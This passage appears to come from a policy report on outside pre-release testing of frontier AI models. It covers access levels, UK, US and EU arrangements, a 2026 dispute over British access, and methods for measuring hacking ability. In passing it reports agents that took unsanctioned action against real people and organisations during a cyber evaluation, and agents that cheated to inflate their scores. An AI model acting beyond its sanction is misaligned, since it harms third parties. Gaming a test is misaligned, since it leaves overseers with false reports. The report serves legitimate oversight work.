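| Model | Black-box, including helpful-only versions, earlier copies and raw chain of thought | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and filter responses | Adds full internals, custom training objectives and direct access to filters |
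| Information | Training topics, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, a fairly full account of safeguards | Adds internal test methods and the settings used to run the model | Adds a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

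For Sonnet 4.5, a leading company allowed about a quarter of the time that AL1, the lowest level, calls for.

The paper calls AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. That seems fair for access to the model itself, since OpenAI and others have given outsiders fine-tuning, log-probabilities and sampling controls at one time or another. Giving evaluators enough time is harder. A week of fine-tuning access would meet AL2 for model access but fall well below AL1 for time, so a company that advertises a level should say which parts of it the evaluators got.

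### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about trade secrets and theft. Researchers have used even log-probabilities to work out hidden details of a model's size and design. Activations and gradients reveal more, and in the worst case could help someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyber-attack. People who test several companies' models may unintentionally carry know-how from one company to another.

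Charnock and colleagues also list damage to a company's reputation, if worrying behaviour became public, as a reason for limiting access. This reason deserves much less sympathy than the others, because the test is meant to find worrying behaviour. A company that limits access to avoid embarrassment is limiting the part of the test that the public most needs.

Staff time is a more ordinary obstacle. Someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a launch. A longer test may also delay the release.

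A controlled interface is the most practical answer to the security worries. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the team sends it requests and receives the results. These requests can include fine-tuning the model or returning log-probabilities. The developer can add accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each tester needs, and logs of everything the testers do. For documents, companies can borrow a practice from other industries and have inspectors read them in a supervised room on site.

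Secure computing could allow further evaluation without exposing confidential information. A secure enclave is a sealed-off computing environment in which an evaluator can test a company's model without either party seeing the other's secrets. This would also protect evaluators, who may not want a developer to see their test questions and train the next model on them. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a fact about its model or data, such as that the model got a particular score on a particular test, without revealing the model or data. Neither tool is ready for routine use on the largest models, because both have to become more efficient at large computations and enclaves still need all parties online at once.

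To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies use standard terms, rather than negotiate each test from scratch, and name an employee to coordinate the work. AEF-1, one attempt at a standard, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. These measures take time to set up, but a company that releases several models a year should soon recover that time.

The security case against grey-box access looks weak when the evaluator is a government team. Its members can hold clearances, and NIST has said that CAISI's agreements support testing in classified environments. The case against white-box access is stronger, at least until the tools improve.

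### What entitles a team to access

Four arrangements now give outside evaluators some claim to access a model before its release. Only one, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, puts a duty on the developer, and it applies only to companies that have signed it.

| Arrangement | Does the developer have to take part? | Length of the test window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK agreements with AISI | No | Varies; less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
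| CAISI's agreements | No | None given in the May 2026 announcement |
| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Up to 30 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if it has signed | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand access to a model. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether it would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point of use (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

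Parliament has also had trouble finding out how well the agreements work. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested. Five months later, however, the government told the Lords about Mythos and Fable. If ministers announce only the models that AISI receives, outsiders cannot tell how often developers refuse access.

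**CAISI's agreements.** The US centre's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, were memoranda of understanding with no legal force (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and joint research.

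Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. That is a slight exaggeration, since Meta was not among the five labs. The article also noted that CAISI had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the bills that would grant it. So a company could stop cooperating, and an administration could change or close the centre without asking Congress.

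**Executive Order 14409**, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a separate access route for models with advanced hacking abilities ("covered frontier models"). A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give officials the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence or permit.

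An earlier draft of the order had a window of up to 90 days, but the final version cut it to 30 after industry representatives objected that it would slow down releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The limit is a maximum, so a developer that hands over a model two days early has still taken part. Thirty days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest window in the American order is roughly the shortest that the EU Code treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

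The order also covers only cyber-attacks. A model that was very good at helping people make pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI's agreements are broader, and it is unclear how the order and the agreements work together when a company takes part in both.

The administration finished the framework for this route by its 1 August deadline, but was still keeping it confidential in September. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start to use it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and called the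 process "productive".

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a public list of hacking tests would help developers train for them and attackers learn from them. There seems to be less reason to hide the names of participating companies or the length of each review. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if reviews were too short to find the risks. Outsiders can't check for any of these problems while the framework is hidden.

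Signatories to the EU Code of Practice have to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code defines "appropriate" by three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and "more innovative" methods that go beyond it. It doesn't specify what these mean for access to a model. Charnock and colleagues interpret them as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but admit that other readings are possible.

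The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most of the serious risks and test methods it covers. A one-week window like Sonnet 4.5's would be hard to defend under that standard unless the developer could show that the evaluation was unusually simple.

When a duty is defined by best practice, meaning what companies generally do, the standard stays low if they all give little access. Only the Code's fixed number of days avoids this problem. The duty is also owed to external evaluators in general, so it might lead a company to hire a private firm for a month, but it does not entitle AISI or CAISI to anything.

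### The dispute over British access

In autumn 2026 AISI discovered how much its access depended on the US government. A warning had come in June, when the government temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, and AISI was not one of them. ITPro reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. Anthropic gave no public reason. It said in its launch announcement that only a set of American organisations had the model, and that it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, including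 foreign ones.

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, played the matter down in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chaired the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. In a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so AISI had not been singled out. He added that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

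On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official explained that the developers were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

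The timing was awkward for Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had spent part of that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety and had met Trump on 22 September. Trump dismissed worldwide AI rules as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Anthropic probably withheld Mythos 5.1 because the White House asked it to, given the official's description of the policy and Anthropic's remark about coordinating with the government, but neither party has confirmed this. The policy did not always exclude AISI, since OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the American review and AISI still tested it before release.

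According to Politico, the request was about who went first, but that order can still amount to a ban in practice. If American officials use their full 30 days and the company launches the next day, AISI gets no time to test before release. Even a shorter American review could leave AISI only a few days, too few to rerun tests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Narayan announced the next day that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He had lobbied for the change, and he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

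Narayan also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not give a full list. On how long the arrangement might last, he said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The known damage was small. AISI missed one model, which the public could not use, and ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Voluntary access had also brought AISI many benefits over three years, including early access to models that almost nobody else outside the companies could examine.

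But the episode showed what the agreements had hidden, that AISI needs the consent of the developer and, for most frontier models, of the developer's government as well. Britain has no major AI developer, so it had little to bargain with. AISI's technical skill is the main reason companies want it to test their models, but that skill did not protect its access. Lobbying and a royal summit restored the access, and another disagreement could end it again. AISI already had reasons to stay on good terms with the companies, and it may now also have a reason to avoid findings that would annoy Washington.

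A British law requiring testing before release could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain. A company that wanted British customers would then have a strong reason to resist a request like the one in September. The law would help much less with a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations, because there was no British sale to put a condition on.

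## Deciding what to test and fixing the plan in advance

A team that has a model for only a week has to make most of its decisions about testing before the model arrives. It begins by choosing which dangers to look for. The AI Security Institute starts with the harms that could be largest and tries not to duplicate other testers' work.

### From an ability to a harm

Before designing a test, evaluators write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to real damage. A minister needs this account to judge how worrying a score of 60% on a hacking test is. Evaluators look for the step where AI help would make the most difference, then design a safe task to stand in for that step.

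*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) models the risk of cyberattacks with six numbers. The first two are how many groups would try a certain kind of attack and how many attempts each would make in a year. The next three are the chances of completing each stage of the attack after completing the stages before it. The last is the economic damage from a successful attack. Multiplying all six gives the expected damage per year.

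Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year. They get into a company's network 20% of the time. Once inside, they take control of the network 5% of the time, and when they do, they extort the company half the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 5 succeed. If each success costs £2 million, the damage is £10 million a year.

If an AI model helped the criminals, even perfect help with extortion would only double the damage, because they already succeed at that stage half the time. Perfect help with getting in would multiply it by five. Raising the chance of taking control from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten, to £100 million, so this is the stage to test. AI could also make attacks cheap enough for many more groups to try. A test that records only whether the model succeeds would miss this, which is one reason to record what each attempt costs.

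The team can't let a model attack a real company, so it needs a substitute. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has no deliberately planted way in. The model's goal is to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. An intruder who did this on a real network could control the company's research systems.

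Estimating realistic numbers for a risk model is much harder than multiplying them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) first estimates each number for a world without AI, then uses scores on hacking benchmarks to estimate how much AI would raise it. Human experts and language models both provide estimates. Converting a score to a probability takes a lot of judgement, so the final figure for damage is much less certain than it looks. Risk models are probably more useful for showing which step to test than for predicting losses.

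A risk model also specifies who the attacker is. If the worry is about beginners, the test prompts should look like ones a beginner would write. The AI Security Institute suggested taking them from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems. The institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a poor score at breaking into websites is weak evidence that the model is poor at analysing compiled software.

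### Thresholds and baselines

Capability thresholds help a team use a risk model to make decisions. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that it eventually wanted to attach a set of tests to each threshold and define beforehand which results would count as crossing it. Defining this early matters because by the time the results come in, the developer usually has a launch date and a reason to argue for a different threshold.

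OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking shows how hard it is to write a good threshold. A model crosses it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems in the real world, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. "Many" is vague, and no test on a simulated network can fully settle whether a model meets the real-world part. OpenAI dealt with this by saying that GPT-6 Astra's early results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. This seems right because it doesn't treat uncertainty as evidence of safety.

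Evaluators also need a baseline score to compare the model's with. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. A model that scored 45% on both would be ahead of the experts in biology and slightly behind them in chemistry.

The risk model determines whether the people in the baseline should be experts or beginners. The team also has to decide whether they can use the internet, how much time they get, and how to make sure they try, because almost any model would look impressive next to people who were rushed or bored.

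Comparing a model with other models is cheaper. In July 2026 AISI reported that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. This kind of baseline is good for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether they are dangerous.

### Why partial credit gives earlier warning

A long test that records only success or failure can hide a model's progress until the ability is almost complete. For example, a model might attempt a 32-step attack in which it has the same chance of passing each step and must stop at its first failure.

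| Chance of passing each step | Chance of finishing all 32 | Average number of steps completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |

In ten attempts each, a model that is 80% reliable per step and one that is 90% reliable would probably both fail every time, although the better one gets about twice as far. A few more points of reliability per step would then raise the success rate from 3% to 52%, and the ability would seem to have appeared suddenly. A team that counts completed steps can see the improvement earlier.

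*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how many steps seven models completed in the 32-step company attack and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The models were released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI reported in April 2026 that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview rarely finished the longer attack but completed 22 steps on average.

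But real steps are not equally hard. A model might complete 30 easy ones and get stuck on the one that matters, so the team also has to look at which step its attempts end on.

### Three tiers of testing

In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying or surprising result in one tier triggers the next. The institute called this scheme an ideal it was still working towards. The last two columns of the table are estimates based on the institute's durations.

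| Tier | What the team does | Time for the tests | Fits in five working days? | Fits in 30 days? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days | Yes, but the report may not | Yes |
| 2, standard | Prompts and tools tailored to the model, new attacks, some expert probing | 1–2 weeks | Only at the short end | Yes |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an experiment on how much the model helps people | Several weeks | No | Partly |

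The scheme saves a lot of time, but a false negative in Tier 1 could end the investigation. The institute acknowledged that it didn't know how well results from one tier predict those from the next. A team could find out by sometimes running Tier 2 on models that looked harmless in Tier 1.

Five working days is tight even for Tier 1, which the institute expected to take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting. Individual tests have also become longer. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A team that started such a run on Monday morning and found a fault on Wednesday would have time for only one more try before the weekend, even if it ran many copies of the model at once.

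Evaluators can test a model in a few days if the test already exists. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra through Zero Energy 12 times between 10 and 13 November 2026, before the model's release, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. But AISI had spent five months building the range, and it published the results more than two weeks after the tests.

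With 30 days, if Tier 1 takes three working days and Tier 2 takes five to ten, the team has 7 to 14 left for Tier 3 and the final report. That is enough for some serious expert red-teaming, but probably not for an experiment with human participants unless the team has recruited them in advance. If the developer's own results suggest a big jump in ability, the team would do better to start Tier 3 on the first day than to work through the tiers in order.

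### Approving the plan before the model arrives

Because testing windows are short, the AI Security Institute (AISI) does as much as possible beforehand. In a step it calls preregistration, the team writes up its risk models, tasks, baselines, scoring rules and planned analysis. It also drafts the report, including the kinds of headline claims it expects to make. Research directors and outside advisers review all this before the team starts setting up the model.

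The plan can't specify the exact prompts and tool settings, because the best ones depend on the model. Instead, the team approves rules for finding them in advance and makes the final choices once it has access to the model. It also tunes the prompts on different tasks from the ones it will score, because the results would overstate the model's ability if it tuned them on the scored tasks.

Preregistration saves time and makes it harder to reinterpret a test after an awkward result. Outsiders benefit less if the plan stays private, because they can't compare it with the final report.

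Reviewers can still miss things. AISI's checks on Zero Energy missed a router set-up error that let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. Before the model arrives, a team should also decide what it may change without abandoning the plan if it discovers a fault like this halfway through.

### How quickly a plan goes out of date

AISI tracks progress in hacking with a measure called the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Evaluators work out how long each task would take a human expert, then measure how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. From this they estimate the task length at which the model would succeed at a given rate, such as 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon was 16 minutes.

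In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially beat both trends. AISI published these figures in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but it couldn't tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

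The revision makes a large difference to a plan. A team planning a year ahead should expect models to handle tasks almost three times as long as they can now if the doubling time is eight months, and almost six times as long if it is 4.7 months.

The February estimate was fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. METR's results on software tasks implied a similar figure of 4.2 months. The evidence on task length is weaker. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer.

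The estimate also depends on how much computing the model may use. The AI Security Institute (AISI) capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Such limits used to have little effect on results, because most models stopped making progress early in an attempt. AISI found that this had been changing since November 2025, and that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

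AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. If the trend behind the 4.7-month estimate steepened by the same amount, the doubling time would be about three months. The best models' time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 with the larger budget. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May, so the 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation.

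By then the suite could hardly separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the cap. Without the cap, scores were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed both of AISI's original cyber ranges.

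AISI responded by building a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which was Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The first time AISI used the range, both Astra models solved it in every completed run. Zero Energy still separates them from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it, but the two Astras' results differ only in speed and cost.

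Other testers have had the same trouble. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, Armadin co-founder David Slater said his company had decided by the end of 2025 that public hacking benchmarks were useless. Armadin sells AI-based attack testing, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but AISI's experience suggests he is largely right.

The testing company Irregular's hardest suite leaves more room to measure improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of the 22 simplest challenges at least once but none of the "Elite" ones. Difficulty is hard to grade at the levels in between. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14% on the "Easy" challenges, 15% on "Medium" and 17% on "Hard", so the labels barely reflected how difficult the challenges were for that model.

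### When to retire a test and when to repeat one

A test that every leading model passes is not much use for comparing those models, but it can still be useful for weaker ones. AISI's older tasks were good enough to show how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and an old test can quickly show when a model that anyone can download has reached a level that used to cause concern. Evaluators who stop using a test on leading models should usually keep it for weaker ones.

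Building the replacement test is more urgent. Zero Energy took five months to build, slightly longer than AISI's February estimate of the doubling time. A team that starts on the next test only when the current one is too easy could therefore spend months unable to measure the best models. It would be safer to start when the best model passes about half the tasks, or earlier if partial scores are rising fast.

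Sometimes a team can repair an old test instead. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and offer two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. This would let AISI test separately whether a model can break in and what it can do once inside.

Released models need repeat tests because what people can do with them keeps changing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed several reasons to test again, including a major update, a new tool such as web search, an option for customers to fine-tune the model, and a new way around its safeguards. Better agent software can matter as much as a new model. AISI reported that on one public set of software engineering tasks in late 2024, the best outside agent software raised the average success rate by almost 40% compared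 with a basic set-up. Falling prices are another reason to retest, since an attack that was too expensive on release day may be affordable a year later.

A small team could not repeat every test after each change. It could run Tier 1 on a fixed schedule and after any major change, and run further tests only if the scores change. AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, which ends a test once the estimate is precise enough.

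### Looking for risks that no test covers

Risk models only help with dangers that someone has thought of. The AI Security Institute tries to find others through goal-based probing, in which experts give a model a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and explore how far it can get. In its scenario-based probing, experts instead check whether the model can help with the known steps of a particular activity, such as a crime. Goal-based probing is more likely to find something new, but it takes a lot of expert time, and a team usually tries each scenario only once, so it can easily miss rare behaviour.

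Evaluators can also find new risks by reading the records of ordinary tests. In 2026 AISI discovered that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later published a test for unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Because the original evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill, a team that kept only the scores could have missed the incident. A good plan therefore includes time for reading records, even when the scores look normal.

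### How stand-in tasks can mislead

A stand-in task can be easier than the real thing in some ways and harder in others. Zero Energy was easier to attack because it had no security staff to notice an intruder and AISI had turned off some of Windows' protections for technical reasons. But it also lacked the old, neglected systems that make many real networks easy to break into, as Help Net Security noted. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

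The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that its findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' skill, since better tools or a larger budget could improve their results. But the findings don't set a minimum for how often the models would succeed against real companies, which may have people watching for attacks.

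The best remedy is to check the stand-in against something closer to the harm. In biology, AISI scores written laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, and it tested the scale by confirming in a real laboratory that some of the instructions were feasible. Hacking tests are harder to check this way. Irregular makes the challenges in its hardest suite more realistic by using real software and hardware. A company could also invite a team to run a model against its live network, as companies already do with human hackers, but a model that strayed from the agreed target could do real damage.

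## Measuring what the model can do

Joint teams get most of their capability measurements from two automated methods. They ask the model a large set of questions and have another model grade the answers, or they give the model tools and a goal and check whether it achieves the goal. Both methods can run with little human attention, so they suit a short testing period.

### Question sets

Experts write questions about the part of the risk model that worries them most. For each question, they also write a rubric that lists the points a good answer should contain and how much each is worth. The team asks the model every question, usually several times because its answers vary. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer against the rubric. People should also score a sample of the answers to see how often their scores differ from the judge's.

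The AI Security Institute (AISI) study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used two public sets of this kind. For HealthBench, doctors wrote a separate rubric for each medical conversation, and an answer can earn partial credit. In Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects, an answer is either right or wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, marked both. The researchers set it to always pick its most likely output, so that it would give the same answer much the same mark each time.

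A judge can score answers consistently and still be wrong. It may mark down a correct answer because the wording differs from the rubric's, or reward a long answer that mentions all the right terms but gets the procedure wrong. This is a serious problem in chemistry and biology, where a recipe with one wrong temperature could satisfy most rubrics and still fail in the laboratory. AISI has published a statistical framework for estimating how reliable a judge is, but the framework can't fix a rubric that leaves out the step people usually get wrong.

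The questions can also make a model look more capable than it is. If a model's training data included a public question and its answer, its score goes up without any gain in ability. Random guessing gets an average of 25% of four-option multiple-choice questions right.

Scores also depend on which answer the team counts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers to each question and credited the best one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse, so counting only the last submission would have lowered their scores. Patients don't have a rubric, so they wouldn't know which answer to keep.

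Question sets are quick to run and cover many topics, but the best models no longer fall short on knowledge. The UK government reported in December 2025 that models were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. Testing whether a beginner could use that knowledge at a laboratory bench requires trials with people.

### Agent tasks

An agent task runs on an isolated computer or network that the team can reset after every attempt. The team installs the target, gives the model tools such as a command line, and states the goal. Agent software runs each of the model's commands on the computer and sends back the output. This continues until the model reaches the goal, gives up or uses up its budget.

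Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens. The count often includes everything the model reads as well as everything it writes. An agent rereads much of its own history at every step, so a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens.

Hacking and software tasks are simpler to score than written answers because they don't need a judge. In a capture-the-flag task, the standard hacking exercise, the team hides a string of characters (the "flag") in the target system, and the model has to break in to find it. For software tasks, the team runs the model's code through tests written in advance.

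AISI has a suite of 96 narrow hacking tasks, and its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. Of the 70, 18 are for people with a technical background but little security experience (such as data analysts), 25 are at apprentice level, 19 are at practitioner level, and 8 are at expert level, which requires at least ten years' experience. Each model gets five attempts at each task. Because there are only eight expert tasks, a model that solves one more of them on every attempt gains 12.5 percentage points at that level.

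Agent tasks can go wrong in more ways than questions can, because every attempt also depends on the tools and software around the model. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports a systematic review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The reviewers found refusals and faulty tool use, which evaluators would mistake for a lack of ability if they looked only at the pass rate. These faults are often easy to fix once found. When the open Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks that involved taking compiled software apart, AISI retried until it complied. Cheating, by contrast, inflates the score.

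An accurate score may not show why a model failed. A model that stalls halfway through a simulated attack may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of its plan. AISI can't tell these causes apart from its progress curves alone. The difference matters for forecasting because better agent software might fix a planning problem without anyone training a new model.

### Why elicitation decides the result

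Every score describes a model together with its instructions, tools and budget. A model that succeeds without cheating has the ability being tested, but one that fails might still succeed if somebody else used better tools or more patience. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability during testing. A team that does it badly can report that a model is harmless when it isn't, and attackers have months after release to do it better.

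McFadyen and colleagues measured how much very simple elicitation achieves. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks that don't test hacking. The models got far larger budgets than usual and summarised their earlier work whenever the history grew past 130,000 tokens. They could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but a judge ended the attempt if three answers in a row meant the same thing. Half of the attempts gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, while the rest only confirmed that the software had saved it.

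Letting models resubmit answers raised scores on all five benchmarks, including by 6 points on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and by 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the model learned whether its answer was right and 9 points without that feedback.

The right figure to use depends on the risk. Hackers usually find out at once whether they have broken in, so it is fair to give a model the same feedback in a hacking test. People following a recipe for a pathogen may not find out whether it worked for weeks, if ever, so a chemistry or biology score with feedback would probably overstate how much the model could help them. Feedback also lets a model find a short answer by repeated guessing.

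When a team compares models, its elicitation has to be thorough and equal across them. AISI said it had probably slightly underestimated the open models in its comparison, because it had made no special effort to tune its set-up to them.

### How computing budgets change measured ability

The simplest form of elicitation is to let the model work for longer, which has made a real difference in hacking tests since late 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports tests in which AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks with very large budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

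Success rates rose with larger token budgets for both old and new models, but the new ones gained more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

Under that pattern, the number of tokens needed for further gains grows quickly. Suppose each doubling adds 4 points, an invented figure. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, a little over four doublings, would add about 17 points. Gaining another 17 would require increasing the total to a billion tokens.

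At 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. If that average held for the whole suite, five attempts at each of the 96 tasks would cost about $4,800, which is very little for a national institute. AISI warned, however, that total costs grow with the number of tasks and repeats, and that its samples were big enough to show the effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

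AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer with a capability threshold of 20% would release the model based on the first test and hold it back based on the second.

Irregular proposes another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. Cost per success is high when the token budget is small, because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that would fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible place for a team to stop, and that lowest cost also indicates what an attack would cost a criminal.

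In mid-2026 AISI followed up with tests in several fields. For 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve the task with the time a skilled person would take. The minimum number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time. For example, The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

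A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for risk. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, so a single old task is a poor guide to progress.

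Larger budgets don't raise scores on every benchmark. McFadyen and colleagues compared the average score of six models at each benchmark's usual budget with their average at a much higher limit.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
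| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

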